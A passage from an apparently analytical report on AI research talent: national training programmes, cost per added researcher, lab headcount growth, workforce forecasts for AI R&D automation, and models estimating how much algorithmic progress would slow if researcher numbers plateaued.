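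A second phase brought total enrolment to at least 16,314 by 2024–25, according to the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026). Few of these people become researchers straight away. Of the 239 students who started in 2023–24 and answered a later survey, 12% had begun a doctorate. At that rate, about 500 of that year's 4,250 students would have begun one, but the respondents probably weren't typical, because fewer than 6% of students answered and scholarship holders were heavily over-represented. Some of the doctorates may also be in other subjects.

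AI Singapore, a national programme, runs an apprenticeship scheme in which people spend nine months on projects for companies, supervised by full-time engineers. Apprentices contribute S$817.50, according to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?*, and sponsors pay the programme fee and a monthly stipend. The scheme has trained about 50 people a year. More than 85% took jobs related to AI engineering at other organisations, and the rest joined AI Singapore. When the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how many of each year's graduates AI Singapore had hired, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information referred him to an answer from the previous day, which had no yearly figures.

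Most of these apprentices build AI applications for companies, so few of them would count as AI researchers under a narrow definition. The US$50 million also pays for a fellowship for early-career researchers, which had made four awards by February 2026.

### China's expansion

China has expanded ordinary university degrees on a far larger scale. The Ministry of Education approved the first 35 bachelor's degrees in AI in 2019, and their first students graduated in 2023. Hundreds of universities now offer one. These degrees have no single national budget like those in the table, so their cost per person can't be calculated in the same way.

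Doctoral training has grown too. According to the ministry's annual bulletins, Chinese universities admitted about 84,000 doctoral students across all subjects in 2017 and 153,000 in 2023, an increase of more than 80%. The total number of doctorates awarded rose by only half, from about 58,000 to 87,000, because most students in the larger intakes were still studying. In 2021 CSET projected that China would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Only a small share of these doctorates in either country are in AI.

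People disagree about how good the new graduates are. When the number of student places grows this fast, supervisors may have less time for each student, and universities that open AI departments have to find people who can teach the subject. However, CSET found that much of the doctoral growth came from strong universities. Most of DeepSeek's staff trained in China, which shows that the best Chinese universities can train frontier researchers. But DeepSeek can choose from the strongest graduates in the country, so its staff are weak evidence of the average graduate's ability.

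### How many would have trained anyway?

A training programme adds to the workforce only the people who would not otherwise have entered it. Economists call this additionality. Suppose a government funds 1,000 places and 40% go to people who would have trained anyway. The programme then adds 600 people. If it costs £201 million, as the first wave of British centres did, that is £201,000 per place but £335,000 per added person.

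| Share who would have trained anyway | People added | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | £201,000 |
| 40% | 600 | £335,000 |
| 70% | 300 | £670,000 |
| 90% | 100 | £2,010,000 |

These are costs per student. If only half of the 600 finish and go into AI research, each added researcher costs £670,000.

The example assumes that nobody takes the places the 400 would otherwise have filled. Where departments reject most applicants, as American computing departments do for doctorates, a student who accepts a new government-funded place frees another place for someone else. The programme could then add close to 1,000 people, even though 400 of those it funds would have studied without it. But universities can usually admit more fee-paying students to conversion courses without extra public money, so a scholarship for someone who would have paid the fees doesn't increase the number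 of students.

A funder can also offset the gains from one programme by cutting another. EPSRC, the largest funder of British doctorates in engineering and the physical sciences, spent about £200 million a year on doctoral training through three kinds of grant (EPSRC, 2021). If it paid for AI centres by cutting the other grants, the number of AI students would rise while the total number of doctoral students stayed the same. And if a programme attracts someone who would otherwise have trained abroad, the country gains a researcher but the worldwide number doesn't change.

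### Do evaluations measure this?

None of the evaluations of these programmes uses a comparison group to measure how much the programme added. Canada comes closest, with a survey in which 42% of chairholders said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money and 61% said they had considered a post abroad. But chairholders have a reason to praise the programme, and many people consider a job abroad without taking it. The answers also concern professors, not the students they train. The 2022 evaluation was meant to include a survey of trainees, but ISED explains that contact details were available for only one small group of early-career researchers.

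The Office for Students compared students on the funded conversion courses with those on similar courses elsewhere. Women made up 41% of students on the funded courses and 33% on the others. Among students from the UK, 71% of those on the funded courses had a first degree in a distant subject, compared with 37% on the others. This is good evidence that the programme changed who studied AI, but the evaluation has not yet modelled how many scholarship holders would have taken a course without the money.

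Mellors-Bourne gives indirect evidence that the UK's new funded master's courses in AI and data science didn't simply take students from existing ones. In 2020–21, the number of people starting master's courses in these subjects was more than a third higher than the year before, and 18% of them were on the funded courses. For every 100 students who started the year before, about 134 started in 2020–21, 24 of them on funded courses and 110 on others. Some of the 24 might still have enrolled elsewhere, since demand was already rising.

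Data on the other programmes are mainly headcounts. UKRI surveys the new AI centres each year for the numbers of interviews, offers and acceptances, and Singapore reports how many apprentices found jobs. The UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Report*, which covers AI master's degrees designed with industry, leaves out student outcomes, partly because the organisation involved didn't have to collect data on individual students.

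Evaluators could run a better test cheaply by following the applicants who missed out on conversion scholarships. In 2024–25 English universities received 1,974 eligible applications and awarded 810 scholarships. If 40% of the unsuccessful applicants took a similar course anyway, roughly 40% of the winners probably would have done so without a scholarship, as long as the two groups were alike. Universities could make them alike by drawing lots among equally good candidates.

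### Teachers, computers and departures

Funding can expand taught courses quickly, as it did in England. But many intakes there grew to more than 100 students, and universities struggled to give individual help to students who had never programmed or knew little mathematics. Doctoral students need much more of a supervisor's time. Some programmes can train their own teachers. For example, apprentices who stay at AI Singapore help to run the scheme for later groups. Canada's chairs add supervisors directly.

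Compute can arrive too late for the students who need it. Canada set aside C$40 million for computers for AI researchers, but most steps ran one to two years behind schedule. Buying the equipment and agreeing how to share the chips both took longer than planned. The project was due to spend about C$619,000 in 2022–23 but spent nothing. A two-year master's student who started when the machines were due could have graduated before using them. The government has since committed C$2 billion to computing for AI.

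Graduates and professors may also leave for other countries or for companies. CIFAR's Elissa Strome told The Logic that Silicon Valley firms offer a lot of money, but some leading researchers still choose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the colleagues. Graduates who join companies are usually not lost to AI research, and many of the British centres' sponsors presumably hope to hire some. Professors who join companies may also keep doing research, but they leave the country with fewer people to supervise students.

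### Could the graduates arrive too late?

Some people expect AI systems to do most AI research within a few years. If they are right, many students who start British doctorates in 2026 will graduate into a field that no longer needs them for the work they trained to do. This is a serious objection to programmes that take four years or more, but a weaker one to a nine-month apprenticeship or a one-year master's course that costs the government £1,800 per student.

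The usual reply is that trained people would still be useful if AI took over the research, because they could check what AI systems produce, apply AI in medicine or industry, or teach. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of AI taking over before the students finish, and that each graduate would then be worth a third as much as a researcher who arrived in time. The average graduate would be worth two thirds as much as that researcher, which is equivalent to raising the cost per added person from £335,000 to about £500,000. If graduates had no other use, the equivalent cost would be £670,000.

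A slow training programme is also insurance in case AI takes longer to automate research than many people expect. Countries would then want more researchers in the 2030s, and they can't train them at short notice. This is a reason to fund doctoral places steadily, especially for students who learn mathematics, programming and experimental methods that they could use elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to train large numbers of people in techniques that only a few frontier labs use.

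## What do forecasts of the AI research workforce assume?

Most forecasts assume that the number of human AI researchers will grow fast until about 2030 and more slowly after that. There are data on past growth, at least for a few companies. But the date of the slowdown is a judgement, because nobody knows how many people could do the work or how quickly they could learn it.

### How fast are the labs growing?

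According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025, so its staff grew by an average factor of about 1.9 a year. It had about 770 employees in November 2023, which means its staff grew by about 50% a year before then and at a rate of almost threefold a year after.

Estimates of company staff numbers for autumn 2025 differ widely. Epoch AI bases its counts on company statements and media reports, and tries to count full-time, permanent employees rather than part-time contractors. Market research firms such as PitchBook and LeadIQ often report higher numbers.

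| | Staff in autumn 2025, market research firms | Growth on those figures | Growth on Epoch AI's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0 times a year | 1.7 times a year |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4 times a year | 3 times a year |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4 times a year | – |

At the growth rate in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI wouldn't reach 7,400 employees until 2027. The market research firms don't publish their methods, and Noam Brown of OpenAI has cautioned against the higher numbers, so Epoch AI's counts are probably more accurate for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's growth is also hard to interpret because Google formed it in 2023 by merging two of its AI groups, which added people to the count who already worked at Google.

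Total staff includes people in sales, support and legal work, and their share may be rising. To take an invented example, suppose half of OpenAI's 300 employees did research in 2021 and a quarter of its 3,000 did in 2025. The number of researchers would then have grown fivefold while total staff grew tenfold, or about 1.5 times a year compared with 1.9. The low share of research roles among the labs' job openings in 2026 also suggests that research staff are growing more slowly than total staff. But Anthropic's research staff grew about as fast as its total staff, by about 150% in a year according to the data provider People in AI.

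The wider field has grown more slowly, though how much more slowly is unclear. According to a 2022 paper cited by 80,000 Hours, the number of machine learning papers published per year doubled about every two years, or grew 41% a year. Stanford HAI's count of all AI publications rose by only 6.3% in 2024. The two counts cover different subjects and years, and neither directly measures the number of researchers.

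All of these rates are higher than the growth rate of research as a whole. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that research grew twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, which is only about 3.4% a year.

### A slowdown in the early 2030s

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argues that if the research workforce has to double every one to three years, the field will eventually run out of people to recruit. He thinks growth can "easily continue to the end of the decade" and will probably start to slow in the early 2030s. He calls this "my read" and doesn't estimate the size of the talent pool. He also says it is hard to define who is advancing AI capabilities rather than selling products or doing other machine learning research.

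Todd expects compute to slow at about the same time. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and even at full capacity it may supply only enough for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, training compute would grow about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth recently. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically, it might take five to seven.

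The last range implies a sharp fall in algorithmic progress. At 80,000 Hours' estimate of twelvefold growth a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If physical compute grew only 1.5 times a year, reaching the same total in five years would require algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.8 times a year, and in seven years 1.4 times, compared with about threefold now. Todd doesn't give these rates, and he may mean something broader by progress than effective compute.

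### The leading company's workforce

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Its forecasts concern the workforce of the leading AI company, not the whole field. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how soon that company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI system that could replace its entire coding staff. The modellers set the growth of compute and human labour in advance. They think there is a significant chance that this growth will slow in the near future, and they list recruiting as a possible limit, along with chip production, investment and energy.

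In the December 2025 version, the group projected slower growth in both compute and labour than it had assumed for *AI 2027*. The table shows how this and other changes moved the forecast date for a slightly stricter coding milestone from January 2027 to December 2031, with the model's parameters at their median values.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
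| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates for other parameters | 1 year |

The one-year delay comes from both slower compute growth and slower hiring, and the AI Futures Project doesn't say how much comes from each. The older forecast already assumed that compute and algorithms would improve at half their previous rate after 2028, which a critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* called implausible. The delay is therefore the effect of replacing that slowdown with a sharper one, not of the number of human researchers levelling off.

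Hiring has a limited effect in this model partly because each extra coder adds less than the last. By default, doubling coding labour increases its effective amount by a factor of only about 1.4, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Coders also need compute to run their experiments.

Slower growth in the inputs also makes late dates more uncertain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in compute and human labour slows over time in its model. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, each step towards it therefore takes longer, so the possible dates spread out over many years.

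The group has since moved its forecasts earlier, but not because it expects more hiring. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. One of its three forecasters called the input series "somewhat rough" and said the group hadn't updated them since December 2025. He now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than he did then, so the compute series may be too low. The labour series is equally old and doesn't reflect hiring in 2026.

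### An abrupt stop in 2029

The most explicit labour forecast comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. The table compares this with two alternatives, with labour in January 2026 set to 1 and the start of 2029 as the turning point.

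| January | METR's assumption | Same number of people added each year after 2028 | Doubling continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2030 | 8.8 | 12 | 16 |
| 2032 | 10.6 | 20 | 64 |
| 2035 | 14.2 | 32 | 512 |

METR's assumption is more pessimistic than it looks. Growth of 10% in 2029 adds 0.8 units of labour, compared with 4 the year before, so the net number of people joining would have to drop by 80% in a single year. A shortage of recruits alone would hardly cause that. If the training routes stopped expanding, labour would follow the middle column and by 2035 be more than twice as large as METR assumes. Such a sudden drop would be more likely if labs lost their funding or stopped wanting new people.

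Kwa describes the model's inputs as educated guesses, taken from other forecasts and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the project and puts little weight on the exact dates. The abrupt stop is probably a simplification rather than a prediction.

It also has little effect on the main result, because AI soon supplies most of the labour in the model. If AI systems can do a fraction f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each person does the work of 1/(1 − f) people. When f rises from 50% to 90%, the effective amount of labour rises fivefold, the same increase as about 17 years of workforce growth at 10% a year.

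### Forecasts without a shortage of people

Some forecasts have no limit on the workforce because they leave people out. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

A is the level of algorithms and E is the compute used to research them. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and λ is how strongly progress responds to compute. The equation has no term for researchers, so in this model a hiring freeze would not affect progress as long as compute kept growing. The paper defends leaving researchers out because it keeps the model simple and is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. An appendix adds a term for human labour.

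Fernald and Jones forecast several more decades of growth for science as a whole, where research employment has been growing at about 3% a year. Even if they are right, a workforce growing at 60% a year could reach a limit within a few years.

Even at their present growth rates, the labs might not hit a hard limit before the early 2030s, if we count all employees. At the market research firms' growth rates, OpenAI would have about 1.8 million employees in July 2033 and Anthropic about 2.4 million. For comparison, Walmart already employs 2.1 million people. Together, the two labs would be about two thirds the size of today's American technology workforce of 6.4 million, which is hard to imagine but possible. At Epoch AI's higher growth rate, however, Anthropic alone would have 9.4 million employees.

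Paying 4.2 million people $500,000 each would cost $2.1 trillion a year, while 80,000 Hours puts the annual revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion. It calculates that this revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The companies could afford the staff only if most of that growth happened, and AI systems that brought in that much revenue could probably do a large part of the staff's work.

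### How long until the pool runs out?

If a workforce of N people grows by a factor of g every year, it has N × g^t people after t years. Setting this equal to the size of the pool, P, and taking logarithms gives:

**years to the ceiling = ln(P/N) / ln(g)**

P includes the people who already do the work. The workforce grows tenfold in 3.3 years if it doubles each year, 4.9 years if it multiplies by 1.6 each year, and 6.6 years if it multiplies by 1.41 each year.

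The next table starts from a hypothetical 10,000 researchers. The second row adds 80,000, the rough guess in the section on pay for how many Americans could do AI research and would switch for the right job. The first and third rows use half and double that guess. The last two rows use everyone CSET counts as building AI in the United States, and all the world's researchers.

| Pool, including the present 10,000 | 1.41 times a year | 1.6 times a year | 2 times a year |
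|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 90,000 | 6.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 170,000 | 8.2 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 519,000 | 11.4 years | 8.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 million | 19.9 years | 14.7 years | 10.0 years |

A pool twice as large would last one doubling time longer, which is two years if the workforce grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and one year if it doubles annually. At those rates, a forecaster who gets the size of the pool wrong by a factor of two misses the date it runs out by only a year or two. A mistake about the growth rate can matter much more. The pool of 90,000 would last 12 years at 20% growth a year and 36 years at 6.3%, the rate at which AI publications grew in 2024.

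New people also join the pool while the workforce grows, but this makes little difference. If the workforce has room to grow tenfold and grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, 3% annual growth in the pool extends that growth by only about four months.

The formula dates the slowdown late because it assumes that growth continues at full speed until everyone in the pool has been recruited. In practice, the last people would be much harder to recruit than the first. If growth followed a logistic curve with a ceiling at ten times the present number, it would fall from 60% a year now to about 30% after roughly four years, when half the pool was still outside the field.

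Training and hiring could slow growth even earlier, because a large pool of potential researchers doesn't help much if few of them can move into research jobs each year. An estimated 800 to 1,700 people a year enter AI research in the United States with an AI doctorate or no doctorate. If the country had 10,000 researchers, that would be growth of only 8% to 17% a year, before subtracting those who leave. The estimate omits many start-ups and most experienced scientists who switch fields, so true growth is probably higher.

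The calculation also shows that Todd's forecast barely constrains the size of the pool. The early 2030s are about five to seven years from late 2026. A workforce that doubled every three years would grow about threefold in five years, while one that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in seven. A slowdown in the early 2030s could therefore mean a pool of 30,000 people or one of more than a million.

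### How can a lab outgrow its field?

A lab can grow faster than the field by hiring a larger share of the people already in it. If the lab grows by a factor of a each year and the field by a factor of b, the lab's share of the field grows by a/b. The time it takes is:

**years = ln(final share / present share) / ln(a/b)**

Suppose the frontier labs together employ 5% of AI researchers and double their research staff every year. If the field grows by 20% a year, they will employ half of all AI researchers after about 4.5 years. This would take 6.6 years if the field grows by 41% a year, and 3.6 years if it grows by 6.3%.

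After that, the labs' share of the field could double only once more, and within about one to two years they would have hired everyone. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the field. Their growth would probably slow well before that point, since many researchers want to stay at universities, live in other countries or lack the skills the labs need.

A single lab can keep growing its research staff for longer than all labs combined, because it can also hire from its rivals. Anthropic's research staff was able to grow 150% in a year partly because it was still small. A slowdown at the largest company could come before, after or without a slowdown in the field, so a forecast for one is a poor guide to the other.

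### Which assumptions rest on data?

| Source | Whose work it covers | Growth in human labour | Basis for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People advancing AI capabilities | Fast to about 2030, then slower | Past staff and paper counts; judgement for the slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | The leading AI company | Slower the further ahead | The modellers' projection from December 2025 |
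| METR | Human labour in AI research and development | Doubles yearly to 2029, then 10% a year | Educated guesses |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | None in the main model | None | A simplifying assumption |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | All human research | About 3.4% a year from 1930 to 2020 | Historical estimates, not a forecast |

The data are strongest on the past growth of a few companies, and even there the estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of two or more. The data are weaker on how many of those employees are researchers, and weakest on how many more people could still join. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. None of the forecasts derives its slowdown from the number of doctoral places, visas or people switching fields.

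The forecasts roughly agree on a date, but they borrow from each other, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right. Kwa took his inputs partly from other AI forecasts, and his compute series after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's. Todd cites the same group to support his view that growth in compute will slow.

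## How much would algorithmic progress slow if the number of researchers stopped growing?

If the number of AI researchers stopped growing while compute kept tripling every year, algorithmic progress would probably slow by about a sixth in the long run. AI progress as a whole would slow by less than a tenth, because labs would still train models on more and more chips. As a share of progress, the loss would be more than twice as large if growth in compute slowed too. It could be much larger still if labs can't use chips to replace the missing researchers, and nobody has measured well how far they can.

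### An equation with researchers in it

The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves researchers out, but an appendix adds them:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × (E^(1 − α) × L^α)^λ**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a model needs half as much compute to reach the same performance. |
| dA/dt | How much A rises per year |
| ∝ | "Is proportional to" |
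| E | Experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas |
| L | Labour, here the number of researchers |
| α | Labour's weight in research, between 0 and 1. The weight of compute is 1 − α. |
| λ | How strongly progress responds to research effort |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |

The part in brackets is research effort. If α is a third, 1% more researchers raises research effort by a third of 1%. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles how much A rises each year. If λ is less than 1, for instance because people duplicate each other's work, the gain is smaller.

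Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to effort^λ / A^β. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. In the first section's example of a team of 100, λ and β are both 1.

For the growth rate to stay constant, effort^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. In the long run this gives:

**g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]**

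Each g is a log growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. Something that triples every year has a log rate of 1.10, and something that grows by a factor of 1.6 every year has a log rate of 0.47. Log rates are convenient because they add when quantities multiply, and halving a log rate doubles the time needed for a given gain. The percentage slowdowns in this section are percentage falls in log rates.

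### Where do the values come from?

The appendix sets α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95, and uses Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The first two values come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). But their 0.67 is the weight of compute, which would make labour's weight about 0.33. The appendix seems to have swapped the two weights, although Whitfill co-wrote both works.

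The value of λ/β supports this reading. Ho and Whitfill calculated it by dividing the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (1.1) by a weighted average of the log growth rates of compute (1.3) and staff (0.85). With a weight of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on staff, the ratio is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.95. Swapping the weights would give 1.10.

The swap hardly affects the appendix's conclusion about compute. If compute was tripling every year and its log growth rate halved, the length of task that models can complete would grow 41% more slowly with the appendix's weights and 46% more slowly with the corrected ones. The swap matters much more for researchers, so the examples below show both values of α, though the lower one is the better estimate.

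#### What labs spend on people and chips

Ho and Whitfill estimate the weights from budgets. A lab that wants the most progress for its money will shift spending between chips and people until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. In this equation, that means spending a fraction α of its research budget on people. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute took 59% of the total. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, and included company stock and a broader set of research costs, compute's share rose to about 75%. Their weight of 0.67 for compute is the average of these two shares.

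Other companies' budgets look similar. Epoch AI collected accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026. Research compute made up about 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute in 2025, and about 72% of Z.ai's. Anthropic's share was at least 59%, and could be higher because its staff figures also include other costs.

Anthropic's later accounts allow a rougher check. The company spent $1.7 billion on pay in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, or about $4.5 billion a quarter. Pay was a little over a quarter of the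 two combined, but the pay figure includes sales staff and the compute figure includes serving customers.

So labs probably spend between a quarter and two fifths of their research money on people. These shares may not measure how much people contribute, though. If a lab wants more chips than its suppliers can deliver, it spends less on compute than it would like, and an extra chip is worth more than its price. Similarly, if it can't find enough good researchers at the going rate, an extra researcher is worth more than their pay. Labs may also pay some researchers partly to keep them away from competitors, which would make labour's share of spending higher than its contribution to research.

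#### How strongly progress responds to effort

The estimate of λ/β is weaker. It covers only OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 and assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although growth may have accelerated with reasoning models. It also leaves out research done elsewhere, even though OpenAI builds on academic work. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would raise the ratio, because the number of academic researchers and their compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

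They also tried using the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of λ/β were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure because advances in one field often help another. For example, language models use residual connections, a method that owes much to work in computer vision.

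### A worked example

Suppose that experiment compute and training compute both triple every year, and that the number of researchers grows 1.6 times a year. With α at 0.33, the long-run log growth rate of efficiency is:

**0.95 × (0.67 × 1.10 + 0.33 × 0.47) = 0.85**

Efficiency then grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If the workforce stays constant, the second term in the brackets is zero, the rate falls to 0.70, and efficiency grows by a factor of 2.0 a year. The table also shows two other cases, including a workforce growing 10% a year, the growth rate used in METR's forecast for the years after 2028.

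| Change in the workforce per year | Efficiency growth, α = 0.67 | Efficiency growth, α = 0.33 | Effective compute growth, α = 0.67 | Effective compute growth, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60% | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | 5.7 times | 7.0 times |
| +10% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 6.2 times |
| None | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| −10% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 4.0 times | 5.8 times |

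With α at 0.33, a constant workforce slows algorithmic progress by 17% and growth in effective compute by 8%. With α at 0.67, the value in the appendix, the slowdowns are 46% and 17%. Progress continues even if the workforce shrinks by a tenth every year, as long as compute keeps tripling.

The example's growth rates of 1.9 and 2.3 are at the low end of what researchers have measured. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, or grew 2.8 times a year. The estimate's range is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Forethought prefers a doubling time of about 6 months, or fourfold growth a year, partly because the 8-month estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon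 Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates growth of 3.5 times a year from the length of task that models can complete, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 37 times.

The percentage slowdown in algorithmic progress doesn't depend on λ/β, because λ/β multiplies the growth rate both before and after the number of researchers plateaus. If efficiency triples every year, a 17% slowdown would reduce the yearly gain to about 2.5 times, and a 46% slowdown would reduce it to about 1.8 times.

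The slowdown depends on α, the weight on labour, and on how fast the workforce was growing before. If α is between 0.25 and 0.41, the range that OpenAI's budget suggests, algorithmic progress slows by 12% to 23%. Douglas and Verstyuk's figure of four fifths, which comes from American research organisations in general, would give 63%. With α at 0.33, a plateau would slow progress by 28% if the workforce had been growing 2.3-fold a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's data, and by 8% if it had been growing only 20% a year.

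### Why the slowdown would be gradual

When a lab stops adding researchers, it at first makes progress at the same pace because it still has the same number of people. Its progress slows later, as ideas get harder to find and it doesn't have the extra researchers it needs to keep up the pace.

The equation also gives the speed of this change. The growth rate of efficiency, g, is proportional to effort^λ / A^β. It therefore rises when effort grows and falls when efficiency grows:

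**dg/dt = β × g × (g\* − g)**

Here g\* is the new long-run rate. This is the logistic equation from the section on Price, except that g falls towards a floor instead of rising towards a ceiling. The table uses β = 1 as an illustration.

| Years after the workforce stops growing | Log growth rate, α = 0.67 | Log growth rate, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
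| 5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Long run | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Half of the drop happens in the first 15 months if α is 0.67, and in the first 10 months if α is 0.33. The paper itself estimates that growth rates adjust with a half-life "on the order of months" while compute grows at its current rate.

The adjustment could easily be slower than in the table, since halving β doubles all the times. Nobody has estimated β well on its own, but if λ/β is 0.95 and λ is no more than 1, then β can't be much more than 1. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of discovery. Some estimates are that high, but Ho and Whitfill consider them unrealistic.

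A gradual slowdown reduces efficiency gains less than a sudden one. With α at 0.67, efficiency would rise about 25-fold in five years if the workforce kept growing, and 9.6-fold if it stopped growing. If efficiency growth dropped to its long-run rate immediately, the gain would be only 5.6-fold. With α at 0.33, the gains would be about 69-fold with a growing workforce and 40-fold with a constant one.

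These gaps are small when measured in time. After five years without workforce growth, effective compute would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been if α is 0.33, and six to seven months behind if α is 0.67. The delay would keep growing for as long as the workforce stayed constant.

### What if compute slows too?

Growth in compute and in the workforce could easily slow together, since both depend on how much investors are willing to spend. Todd's forecast for 80,000 Hours has compute growth slowing to about 1.5 times a year, at which point two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years.

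The equation gives similar numbers. The table shows how long it would take, at the new long-run rates, to achieve the gain in effective compute that used to take two years.

| | α = 0.67 | α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute still triples, workforce stops growing | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Compute grows 1.5 times a year, workforce grows 1.6 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| Compute grows 1.5 times a year, workforce stops growing | 6.5 years | 5.9 years |

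Most of the delay comes from compute, which counts twice because labs use it both to train the final model and to run experiments. But researchers matter relatively more when compute grows slowly. With α at 0.33, a plateau in the workforce lowers the log rate by about 0.15 whether compute grows slowly or quickly, which is 18% of the slower rate but 8% of the faster one.

Todd's estimate of five to seven years is therefore reasonable for the long run. The first two years' worth of progress would come sooner, in about four and a half years if β is 1, because algorithmic progress slows gradually. Todd also assumes faster initial growth, with compute rising fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. If λ/β is adjusted to match those rates, the first two years' worth of progress takes five and a half to six years, and each later two years' worth takes seven to eight.

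With β at 1 and α at 0.33, and no growth in experiment compute or the workforce, the first doubling of efficiency would take about 14 months, the second 28 months and the third almost five years.

### Can labs use chips instead of people?

In the equation above, more compute can always make up for fewer researchers, and the percentage increase needed to offset a 1% fall in researchers stays the same however few remain. In practice, compute might be a better or worse substitute. A lab with plenty of chips could test thousands of variants automatically instead of asking a researcher to work out which are promising. But extra chips don't help if researchers don't have time to design the experiments or read the results.

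Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising lab will use σ% more compute per researcher. The equation above assumes that σ is 1. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and compute can drive research almost by itself. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

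The next table shows how much research effort grows over five years if the labour weight starts at 0.33 and compute triples every year.

| σ | Workforce grows 1.6 times a year | Workforce stays constant | Effort lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 142-fold | 130-fold | 8% |
| 1 | 86-fold | 40-fold | 54% |
| 0.5 | 29-fold | 3-fold | 90% |

The middle row repeats the worked example, in which growth over five years falls from 86-fold to 40-fold, a 17% lower log growth rate. In the last row, research effort almost stops growing. If σ is 0.5 and the workforce stays constant, even unlimited compute could only triple research effort, so the growth rate of efficiency would eventually fall towards zero.

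#### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the labs used as a result. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and people are strong substitutes.

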